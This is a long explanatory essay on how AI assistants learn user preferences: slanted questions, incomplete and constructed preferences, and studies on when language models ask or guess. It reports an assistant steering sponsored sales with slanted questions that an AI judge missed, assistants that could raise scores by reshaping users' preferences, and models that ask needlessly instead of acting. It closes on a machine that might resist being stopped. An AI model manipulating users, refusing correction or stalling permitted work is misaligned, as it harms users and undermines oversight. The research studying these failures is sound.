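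Neither user cared much about battery life, so their answers didn't help distinguish the two users. The recommending program started with a prior that treated all three features alike, and it counted the answer as evidence for B. Asking the same question again would only have strengthened the mistake.

Li compared three ways of choosing the question in 40 cases. With neutral instructions, the language model that made the final recommendation chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time. Telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should stay helpful, made no difference. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's raised the rate to 70 per cent. Average utility was then 0.055 lower than with neutral questions, with 12 users worse off and none better off.

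Checking only whether the recommendation fits the answer would miss this. An AI judge rated the recommendation as consistent with the answer in all 20 slanted conversations it examined, although the user's loss exceeded 0.05 in five of them. The judge detected the problem when it assessed whether the question covered the important trade-off.

Li also tried a safeguard that certifies a recommendation only if the user would lose no more than 0.05 under all weights that fit their answer. It certified 34 of the 40 recommendations after neutral questions, but only 16 after slanted ones. When a recommendation was not certified, the assistant also asked a neutral question. This reduced the average loss to 0.0008, the same as when the assistant asked the neutral question first, but 60 per cent of the users had to answer a second question.

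The simplest remedy is therefore to ask a neutral question from the start. The safeguard may still help someone who can't control the questions, such as a shopper using a seller's assistant, if they have a trustworthy program to run it. The experiment doesn't show how common slanted questions are, since the users were simulated, all the cases followed one template, and the harm appeared only when the instructions explicitly called for it.

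## Preferences that are incomplete, constructed or changed by the asking

Even a neutral question can't uncover a preference that the user doesn't have. We calculate the loss from a decision using the user's true utility function, so the loss is a definite number only if there is exactly one such function. If the user doesn't rank two of the options at all, the loss has a range of possible values. If the ranking depends on how the assistant asks, or changes from one month to the next, the loss does too.

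### When neither option is better

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

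A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, where someone neither prefers one option to the other nor regards the two as equally good. Suppose a traveller can't decide between a cheap flight A and a fast flight B, and the airline then takes £5 off the price of B. A traveller who was indifferent would now choose B. One who still can't decide was not indifferent, so their preferences may be incomplete.

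The test doesn't show why the traveller can't decide. Someone who has never taken a night flight might be unmoved by £5 but have a clear preference after trying one. Some philosophers think that in all such cases there is a fact about which option is better, and people don't know it. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can assign probabilities to the possible rankings and maximise expected utility, as the assistant does. John Broome compares the problem to deciding whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Counting his hairs wouldn't settle it, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and that this imprecision "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

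A user's preference between two flights is incomplete, rather than just unknown, if no further fact would settle the ranking. An assistant that doesn't know whether a user is thrifty or hurried can ask, and a user who doesn't know whether they can sleep on a plane can find out by taking a night flight. But if the user's preferences are incomplete, there would be no ranking to find even if they knew everything about both flights and told the assistant everything about themselves. This is hard to establish for a real person, because nobody has all the facts.

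Researchers have looked for signs of incomplete preferences in people's behaviour. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal to treat two options as incomparable if someone would pay a small price to postpone choosing. This test doesn't work if the person expects to learn something useful in the meantime, because the delay would then be worth paying for even if the options were comparable. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) tests for indifference by letting participants select several items from a menu and later pick one of them to keep, so people who are indifferent lose nothing by saying so.

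### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent a person's incomplete preferences, because it assigns every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can still respect every preference the person does have, by giving A a higher expected utility than B whenever they prefer A to B. But A may also get a higher expected utility when the person doesn't rank the two, and the function doesn't distinguish the two cases.

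Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. If *p* and *q* are two options that may involve risk, and *U* is the set, then

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if EU(*p*, *u*) ≥ EU(*q*, *u*) for every *u* in *U*

When the utility functions disagree about two options, the person has no ranking of them. Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and if the possible outcomes meet a technical condition that any finite list satisfies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't work it out.

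Suppose a traveller's set contains every weight on price from 0.2 to 0.8, with the rest on time. At a weight of 0.8, flight A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. At a weight of 0.2, the scores are reversed, so the traveller doesn't rank A and B. Flight B+ is a slightly cheaper version of B, with a cheapness score of 0.05 instead of 0. B+ is better than B at every weight in the set. But at a weight of 0.8, A still scores 0.8 and B+ only 0.24, so the traveller doesn't rank those two either, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A traveller with a single weight of 0.5 would be indifferent between A and B and would prefer B+ to A.

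A set of utility functions may not be able to represent people's actual preferences. It allows preferences to be incomplete but not intransitive, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data in which people's choices were both.

### Why the same set can mean something else

An assistant that uses minimax regret also works with a set of utility functions, and it could have exactly this one, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8. In that case, only one of the weights is the user's and the assistant doesn't know which. The losses from each flight look the same either way:

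| Flight booked | Loss at a weight of 0.2 | Loss at a weight of 0.5 | Loss at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the set represents the assistant's ignorance, one weight is correct and good questions can narrow the range. If it represents incomplete preferences, all the weights belong to the user, and no honest answer can rule any of them out. The loss from booking A then has no exact value between 0 and 0.6. Saying that the weight is above 0.5 with probability 0.6 also makes no sense, because there is no single weight.

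An assistant that confuses the two can learn preferences that the user doesn't have. Suppose it asks "A or B?" and the traveller, who has to choose, says "A". The assistant removes every weight below 0.5 and concludes that the traveller prefers C to B, because C scores 0.7 and B now scores at most 0.5. But the traveller doesn't rank C and B, since B scores 0.8 at a weight of 0.2. Offering "I can't decide" as an answer would avoid this mistake, as long as the assistant didn't record it as indifference.

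Some losses are still definite. If the assistant books B when B+ is available, the traveller is worse off at every weight, whatever scale we use for each utility function. The assistant needs a common scale only if it averages the functions or compares the sizes of their losses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules for choosing when preferences are incomplete. One permits any option that is best under at least one function in the set. A looser rule, which Aumann suggested, permits any option unless some other option beats it under every function. Both rules permit all three flights here. If C scored only 0.45 on both features, it would never be the best flight, because either A or B would score at least 0.5 at any weight. The looser rule would still permit C, because C beats A at a weight of 0.2 and B at a weight of 0.8.

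Minimax regret would select this worse version of C because its largest possible loss is 0.35, compared with 0.6 for A and for B. That is a reasonable precaution for an assistant that doesn't know the user's weight. It is harder to justify to someone whose preferences are incomplete, because they wouldn't choose it under any weight they might settle on.

Permissive rules can also lead to a worse outcome over several decisions. Suppose an assistant books B+, switches to A, and later switches from A to B. Neither switch goes against the traveller's preferences, but the traveller ends up with B after giving up B+. An assistant that follows such a rule therefore needs to keep a record of the options it has given up.

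### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Other users rank the options readily but rank them differently when the question changes. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) is the classic demonstration. In its first experiment, 173 students imagined playing various bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The average winnings were almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94.

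The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and they picked the safer bet about half the time. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

In 42.5 per cent of cases, students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1 per cent of cases. Random mistakes don't explain this difference, since the closest-fitting model with random mistakes alone would make the two equally common. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because the students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money after careful instructions and several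 chances to reconsider, and 11 still reversed at least some of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not by enough. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above the bets' average winnings and the safer bets 7 cents below. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the bets' features directly, so the amount to win has less influence.

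One student interviewed in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study had chosen the safer bet all three times, but valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein pointed out that she could sell him the long shot for 550, exchange it for the safer bet and buy that back for 401. She would gain 149 points and could repeat the process indefinitely. The student saw the problem but didn't think either answer was wrong. He said he would lower his price for the long shot only "to make myself look rational".

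His choices imply that he would lose utility if given the long shot, and his prices imply that he would lose it if given the safer bet. We could keep a single true utility function by treating the prices as biased, and the inflated prices for long shots are some evidence for that. But choices may not be a perfect guide either. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, each way of asking seems to have missed something that mattered in the other. Differences in the amount to lose affected people's choices but not their prices, and the reverse was true of differences in the amount to win.

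If an assistant asks how much a user would pay for each option, it may overestimate how much they value a small chance of something very good. This weakens the case for using money as a common scale.

### Forms that influence the answer

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person works it out in response to a question instead of recalling it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that this is common. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences influences how those preferences form.

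The option that a form selects in advance can greatly affect people's answers. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* describes a study in which Chinese patients with advanced cancer stated what kind of care they wanted at the end of life. When treatment to extend life was the default, 66.0 per cent chose it, compared with 32.6 per cent when comfort care was the default. If the groups were otherwise similar, the default determined the answer for at least a third of the patients. Two versions without a default also gave different results, with 58.1 per cent choosing life-extending treatment on one and 37.2 per cent on the other.

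The study concludes that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment. That may be true of many of them, but patients might also accept a default because they take it as their doctor's advice or are too ill to think about the alternatives. Whatever the reason, a hospital could not use the completed forms to calculate how much utility a patient would lose from comfort care, because the same patient could have made the opposite choice on a different form.

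### Asking the same question again

A simpler check is to repeat a question and see whether people give the same answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so people would be less likely to remember them.

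The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

In an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people similar questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two experiments included 52 people. People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent of the time for three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer.

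People changed their answers most when a weighted sum, fitted to all their choices, gave the two patients similar scores. If these are close calls, the user loses little when an assistant gets one wrong. But the scores can also be similar when strong considerations pull in opposite directions, as they might if one patient would live much longer and the other had waited years. A researcher could distinguish the two by slightly improving one patient's case, for example by adding a year of life. This should shift people's answers noticeably if the choices are close calls, but it might make hardly any difference if their preferences are incomplete.

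Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether people had changed how they decided. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. Models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 per cent, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could come from fitting them to so few answers rather than from a change in how the person decided.

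Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the relationship was weak. One type of personalised model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. A longer interview might not fix this if people's preferences are changing while the assistant learns them.

### Which preference counts

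If a user's preferences change, an assistant has to decide which ones to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant can serve either her earlier preference or her later one.

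An assistant that tries to satisfy whatever preferences users have at the time can score higher by changing those preferences. Suppose a hurried traveller makes 20 trips and can take only flight A or flight C. Booking C every time gives a utility of 0.7 per trip, or 14 in total. But suppose three trips on A would make the traveller permanently thrifty. If utility is measured from 0 to 1 both before and after the change, booking A every time gives 0 for each of the first three trips and 1 for each of the other 17, or 17 in total. An assistant that maximises the traveller's total satisfaction, judged at the time of each trip, will therefore book A, even though all 20 trips have a utility of 0 by the traveller's original preferences.

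Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have an incentive to make users easier to please. Judging outcomes by the user's original preferences removes this incentive, but it can also keep people from changing. If someone begins therapy believing that they deserve to be unhappy, a chatbot that served this initial attitude would encourage it, even if the person would later have come to question it.

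A third possibility is to serve the preferences the person would have if they were well informed. This explains why an assistant should respect the traveller's new preference if they have discovered that they work well on slow flights, but not if they have come to accept slow flights because the assistant hid the faster ones. The utilities could be the same in both cases, so an assistant can't tell them apart from the numbers alone.

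It is often unclear what being informed would involve. For example, living through a medical outcome can change how people rate it, but a patient has to decide before living through it. Some changes of mind don't involve new information. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward but switch to the immediate one when the time comes. Someone who books a cheap 6 a.m. flight may regret it when the alarm goes off at three, although they knew the departure time when they booked.

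It can be hard to tell from choices alone why a person's answers changed. In Keswani and colleagues' study, some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they might have been tired, in which case the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues suggest researchers also ask people to explain their reasons.

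Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences to serve. Each one either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that, in many situations, it allowed the assistant only to do nothing. An assistant doesn't have to choose between the old and new preferences if the same flight is best under both. When they conflict, the latest preference seems the right starting point for an ordinary booking, because the later self has to take the trip. The case for using it is weaker if the assistant helped cause the change, or if the user, like Alice, had asked in advance to be held to an earlier decision.

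### Is one utility function still a useful simplification?

Researchers who design elicitation systems know about these problems. Viappiani and Boutilier call the assumption of a true utility function a "methodological convenience". They ask users to compare options because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and they allow for mistakes in the answers. They also accept that people construct some of their preferences while deciding, and think recommenders should help them do it. But they argue that a system still has to find out what those preferences are, and so still needs methods like theirs.

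This is convincing when a preference stays much the same once someone has formed it. People in the study gave the same answer about the uncontroversial kidney patients at least 99 per cent of the time, so it doesn't matter whether they already had a view or formed one during the study. A utility function that predicts those answers is a good enough guide to what they want.

The reply works less well when different questions lead to different preferences. If a program had recommended whichever bet each student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment had priced higher, it would have contradicted the student's own choice in about 46 per cent of cases. Asking for more prices wouldn't have helped, because the students' prices and choices differed consistently. The program's expected loss could have fallen almost to zero while it kept recommending bets the students would have turned down.

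Comparisons avoid this problem when users will eventually choose between similar options, but they don't prevent defaults from influencing the answers. Two hospitals whose forms have different defaults could each record the same patient's answer accurately and still plan opposite treatments, because each form would have helped to create the preference it recorded.

An assistant can ask an important question in two ways, or change the default, and see whether it would still recommend the same option. If it would, any conflict between the answers doesn't affect the decision. If not, it can show the user both answers and ask which one they stand by. Of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their preference reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how they could lose points. The other two insisted that both of their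 answers were right.

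## When language-model assistants ask and when they guess

People rarely tell a language-model assistant how much price and time matter to them. They write something like "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday", and the assistant either guesses what they want and acts on it or asks a question first. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives the example of someone asking the size of "that jacket" in a room with many jackets. Most people would first find out which one the speaker meant, but language models tend to pick one and answer.

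A question is worth asking if its expected value of information (EVOI) is greater than the burden of asking it. To estimate EVOI, an assistant needs to represent what the user might want and predict how the user would reply. GUIDE represented an investor's possible preferences as 200 guesses at the weights in a formula, which works when preferences fit a fixed formula. For open-ended requests, a system can write its guesses as sentences and weight each one by how likely it is to be true.

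Suppose a language model writes three hypotheses about the Lisbon traveller and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights. The assistant then asks what the trip is for, and the traveller replies, "I'm giving a talk at one o'clock."

| Hypothesis | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
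| "Wants the cheapest flight" | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| "Must arrive by midday" | 3 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.8 |
| "Wants to collect air miles" | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

This is looser than Bayes' rule, because scores of 8 and 2 may not correspond to odds of four to one. But the language model can add a hypothesis after a reply, such as "Wants to arrive the night before", which a system with a fixed list of utility functions can't do.

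### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use beliefs like this in a program called REVOIR. One of their tests uses ambiguous factual questions. For example, the answer to "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or a remake. REVOIR handles such a question in five steps:

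1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean.
2. It scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights.
3. It drafts an answer and grades it under each of the five meanings. The weighted average of the grades is the value of answering now.
4. It proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it plays the user five times, once for each meaning. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, then drafts and grades a new answer. The average grade, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
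5. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, the program asks it. Otherwise, it gives its answer.

The penalty depends on how many words the user has to read and write. It is zero up to a limit, then rises to 1, the highest possible grade, at twice that limit.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. It also relies on one language model to propose the meanings, simulate the user and grade the answers. If the model doesn't propose the 1973 television version, it won't simulate a user who wants it, and a question that would reveal it may not seem worth asking.

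### Cooking for someone with unknown preferences

In another test, the assistant plans and carries out simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for breakfast. The simulated users have preferences that the assistant doesn't know, for example for non-dairy milk or for having drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the result satisfies. These are the scores for users who did not appear in the training data or examples:

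| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples of other users | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model that already knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who did appear in the examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences with 2.1 questions, and the trained model satisfied 44.1 per cent with 9.8. REVOIR therefore did 13 to 15 percentage points better with about a fifth as many questions, and it needed no training for the task.

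The version in the table does well partly because it keeps a separate probability for each preference, and a guess at a single preference is often right. Another version weighs six complete lists of preferences, which are rarely right in full, and without examples it satisfied only 33.0 per cent of new users' preferences.

Even the model that was given the preferences failed to satisfy about a third of them, so much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from poor planning, which asking the user questions would not fix. The score also weights all preferences equally. Using the wrong milk counts the same as serving the drinks late, even if the user is allergic to dairy, so a high score does not guarantee a small loss in utility.

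### When mistakes are cheap to correct

An assistant has less reason to ask first when the user can easily correct a finished action. Suppose the three flights from the earlier example are refundable, and any user who gets the wrong one swaps it and loses 0.1 in utility. With a probability of 0.6 that the user is thrifty, booking A is now worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Asking first is worth 0.95 if the question lowers utility by 0.05 and everyone answers it correctly, so the assistant should book A at once. It should also stop booking the compromise, C, which is worth only 0.9 because both kinds of user would swap it.

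Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with the ambiguous factual questions. With the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its answer was final. When the simulated user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. With the tightest limits, allowing corrections halved the number of questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. A program that asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, plus two corrections, because it does not compare the burden of a correction with that of a question.

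The users in these tests were simulated by language models. Nine people judged whether the answers in a sample of conversations would satisfy the user, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might correct the assistant less often than REVOIR's simulated users did.

### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

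Most assistants don't calculate the value of asking a clarifying question. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When told simply to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

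The models were worse at recognising ambiguity than the first result suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Still, they asked for clarification far less often than their own judgements would have justified. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, and so teaches models not to express uncertainty, but their experiment didn't test this explanation.

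The models were also old by late 2026, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, most of them more recent, on 142 questions with the subject removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7 per cent of the time. They answered the rest, and 52.0 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 per cent when the question was complete. The models stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in fewer than 6 per cent of their answers, so a user would have had little warning that the model was guessing.

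A model can also avoid guessing by answering several meanings of an ambiguous question at once. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this, for instance by listing the actors who played Santa in each version of the film. When the model used some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, but many users would probably rather read a short list than answer a question. This approach doesn't work for booking a flight, because the assistant has to choose one.

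### Asking when one option suits every possibility

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found models making the opposite mistake. In one of their examples, four residents are choosing an apartment, and the rule is to minimise the worst rank that any resident gives it:

| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident's ranking | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
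| Second resident's ranking | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Third resident's ranking | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth resident's ranking | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst rank | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Apartment 1 is the best choice. If the assistant doesn't know whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3, it can still choose apartment 1, because apartment 1 wins either way. But if it doesn't know whether that resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2, it should ask, because apartment 2 would win if the resident preferred it.

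The researchers tested each model on 4,320 tasks, arranged in matched pairs like this one. In some tasks, a preference was missing, the rule for combining preferences was unclear, or no option met the stated requirements. The model could act, ask about a preference, ask about the rule, or propose relaxing a requirement. Acting was correct in exactly half the tasks.

GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6 per cent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It failed to act in 14 per cent of the tasks where acting was right, but made the wrong decision in under 1 per cent of the tasks that called for a question or a relaxed requirement. Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

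### Why models make both mistakes

The two studies gave very different instructions, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Su and Cardie presented an ordinary question to answer, so asking the user something would have meant departing from the task. Li and colleagues listed four permitted responses, three of which delayed acting.

Models also seem better at detecting missing information than at determining whether it would change the decision. A model that hasn't determined this has no good reason either to ask or to act, so it may do whatever the prompt seems to invite. This would explain why models guess when the prompt calls for an answer and ask when it mentions asking.

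Some results from Li and colleagues support this explanation. On half of the tasks, they also asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, and specified the form of the response more precisely. GPT-6-Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 97.6 per cent. Specifying the form alone raised it to 94.6 per cent, so writing out the cases probably helped too. An extra reminder that the model could ask or propose a change made little difference. A more direct test would give a current model the same requests twice, once with asking listed as an option and once without.

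The benchmark's rule isn't always the best one for a real assistant, because it ignores probabilities and the burden of asking questions. Even if an assistant is 95 per cent sure that its user is thrifty, the rule requires a question because no single flight is best for both kinds of user. But the price-or-time question has an EVOI of zero in this case, so the assistant would do better to book A than to ask only that question. GPT-6-Astra's errors on tasks where it should have acted are also errors by the EVOI standard, because a question has no value when one option is best in every case.

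### Training models to ask useful questions

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions, so it doesn't have to simulate conversations before every reply. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this by starting from the value of information and limiting the effort to what users choose to put in. The reward is hard to design because it has to reflect how much a question helps without requiring the whole task to run every time.

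Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about incomplete software bug reports before a separate program tries to fix the bug. Running that program after every practice question would have taken too much computing time, so they measured which kinds of missing information best predicted success. They found that error messages and similar details ranked highest. They rewarded CLARITI for asking about these, for asking questions the user could answer, and for avoiding questions that were generic or already answered in the report.

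| Method | Bugs fixed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete bug report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. It resolved only three more bugs than GPT-5 out of 250, so its main advantage is that it asked 41 per cent fewer questions. About 26 per cent of its questions concerned error information, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's.

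Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 per cent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the conversation. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 per cent, which seems too little to explain such a large drop in success.

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewards the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. "Could you provide more context?" gets a reply that merely repeats the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" gets the year. To score the question, a fixed copy of the model calculates how likely the right answer is with and without the user's reply:

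gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, the gain is 0.81. A second reward gives the model 0.3 for asking at least one question when the request is ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 for asking when the request is clear or not asking when it is ambiguous. The table shows the effect of each reward on questions about financial reports. The answer score measures how closely the words match those of the right answer, from 0 to 1.

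| Rewards for asking | Answer score | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Asking at the right time only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The first reward mainly improves what the model asks, and the second mainly teaches it when to ask. CIGAsk asks a question on 26 per cent of clear requests, and only 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of the users it questions would have made a clear request.

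Both methods relied on complete requests during training. CIGAsk's simulated user had access to what the request left out and answered cooperatively, and the model that scored CLARITI's questions could check them against the full bug report. Training CIGAsk also requires data on which answer is right and which requests are ambiguous. That information exists for financial tables but is much harder to get for a traveller's preferences. CIGAsk's gain measures information, so it ignores how much the user would lose from a mistake.

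### Feeling understood

Clarifying questions also affect how people treat the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half answered none. In both groups, one recommendation met all the stated requirements, and each of the other two broke one. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that users could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it installed within a week.

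| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of flawed recommendations unchanged when the flaw was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that the covered parts were settled, or they may have looked less closely because those parts matched what they had just said they wanted. The experiment can't separate these explanations. General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups.

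The study doesn't show that the questions made participants worse off overall. Recommendations matched their stated preferences better, and participants asked for fewer changes for reasons of taste. Participants also had less at stake than someone who would have to use the lock, and a good assistant would probably make far fewer flawed recommendations than two out of three.

It does show why satisfaction is a poor measure of loss. Both groups received the same proportion of recommendations that broke a requirement, yet the group that was asked questions was more satisfied. Acceptance is no better, since it rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 for flawed ones. A developer who compared the assistants by either measure would prefer the one that asked questions, without learning whether its users had lost less utility. If people like being asked, training on satisfaction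 could even teach an assistant to ask questions that don't affect its decision.

The same problem weakens the case for acting first and relying on corrections. Booking A was worth 0.96 when every hurried user swapped it for B. If only half of them notice the wrong flight in time to change it, booking A is worth 0.78, and asking first is better again.

To measure loss, a developer has to compare the recommendation with something other than the user's reaction, such as a simulated user's known utility function. With real users, a second program or a person can at least check whether the recommendation meets the users' stated requirements. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should check most carefully the parts they asked users about, because users are least likely to check those parts themselves.

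## Whether uncertainty about human utility makes a machine defer

A user can correct an assistant's mistake only if the assistant allows it. A booking program can't refuse correction, but a more capable machine might if it expected to do more good by carrying on. Some researchers hope that a machine unsure of what people want will let them stop it, for the same reason that an unsure assistant asks questions.

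### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on both players' actions and on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over those preferences and learns from what the human does. Researchers now call these assistance games. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences without adopting them, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it aims for that person to have coffee and doesn't want any itself.

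In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the robot knows that this human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If it sees two staples, its average for θ is 1/6. It will learn nothing more before it acts, so it does best to behave as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples. An assistant uses the same averaging shortcut to book a flight.

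The human also has a reason to teach the robot. With θ at 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human working alone would make staples. But the robot would respond by making 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own output is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

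### The off switch as a question

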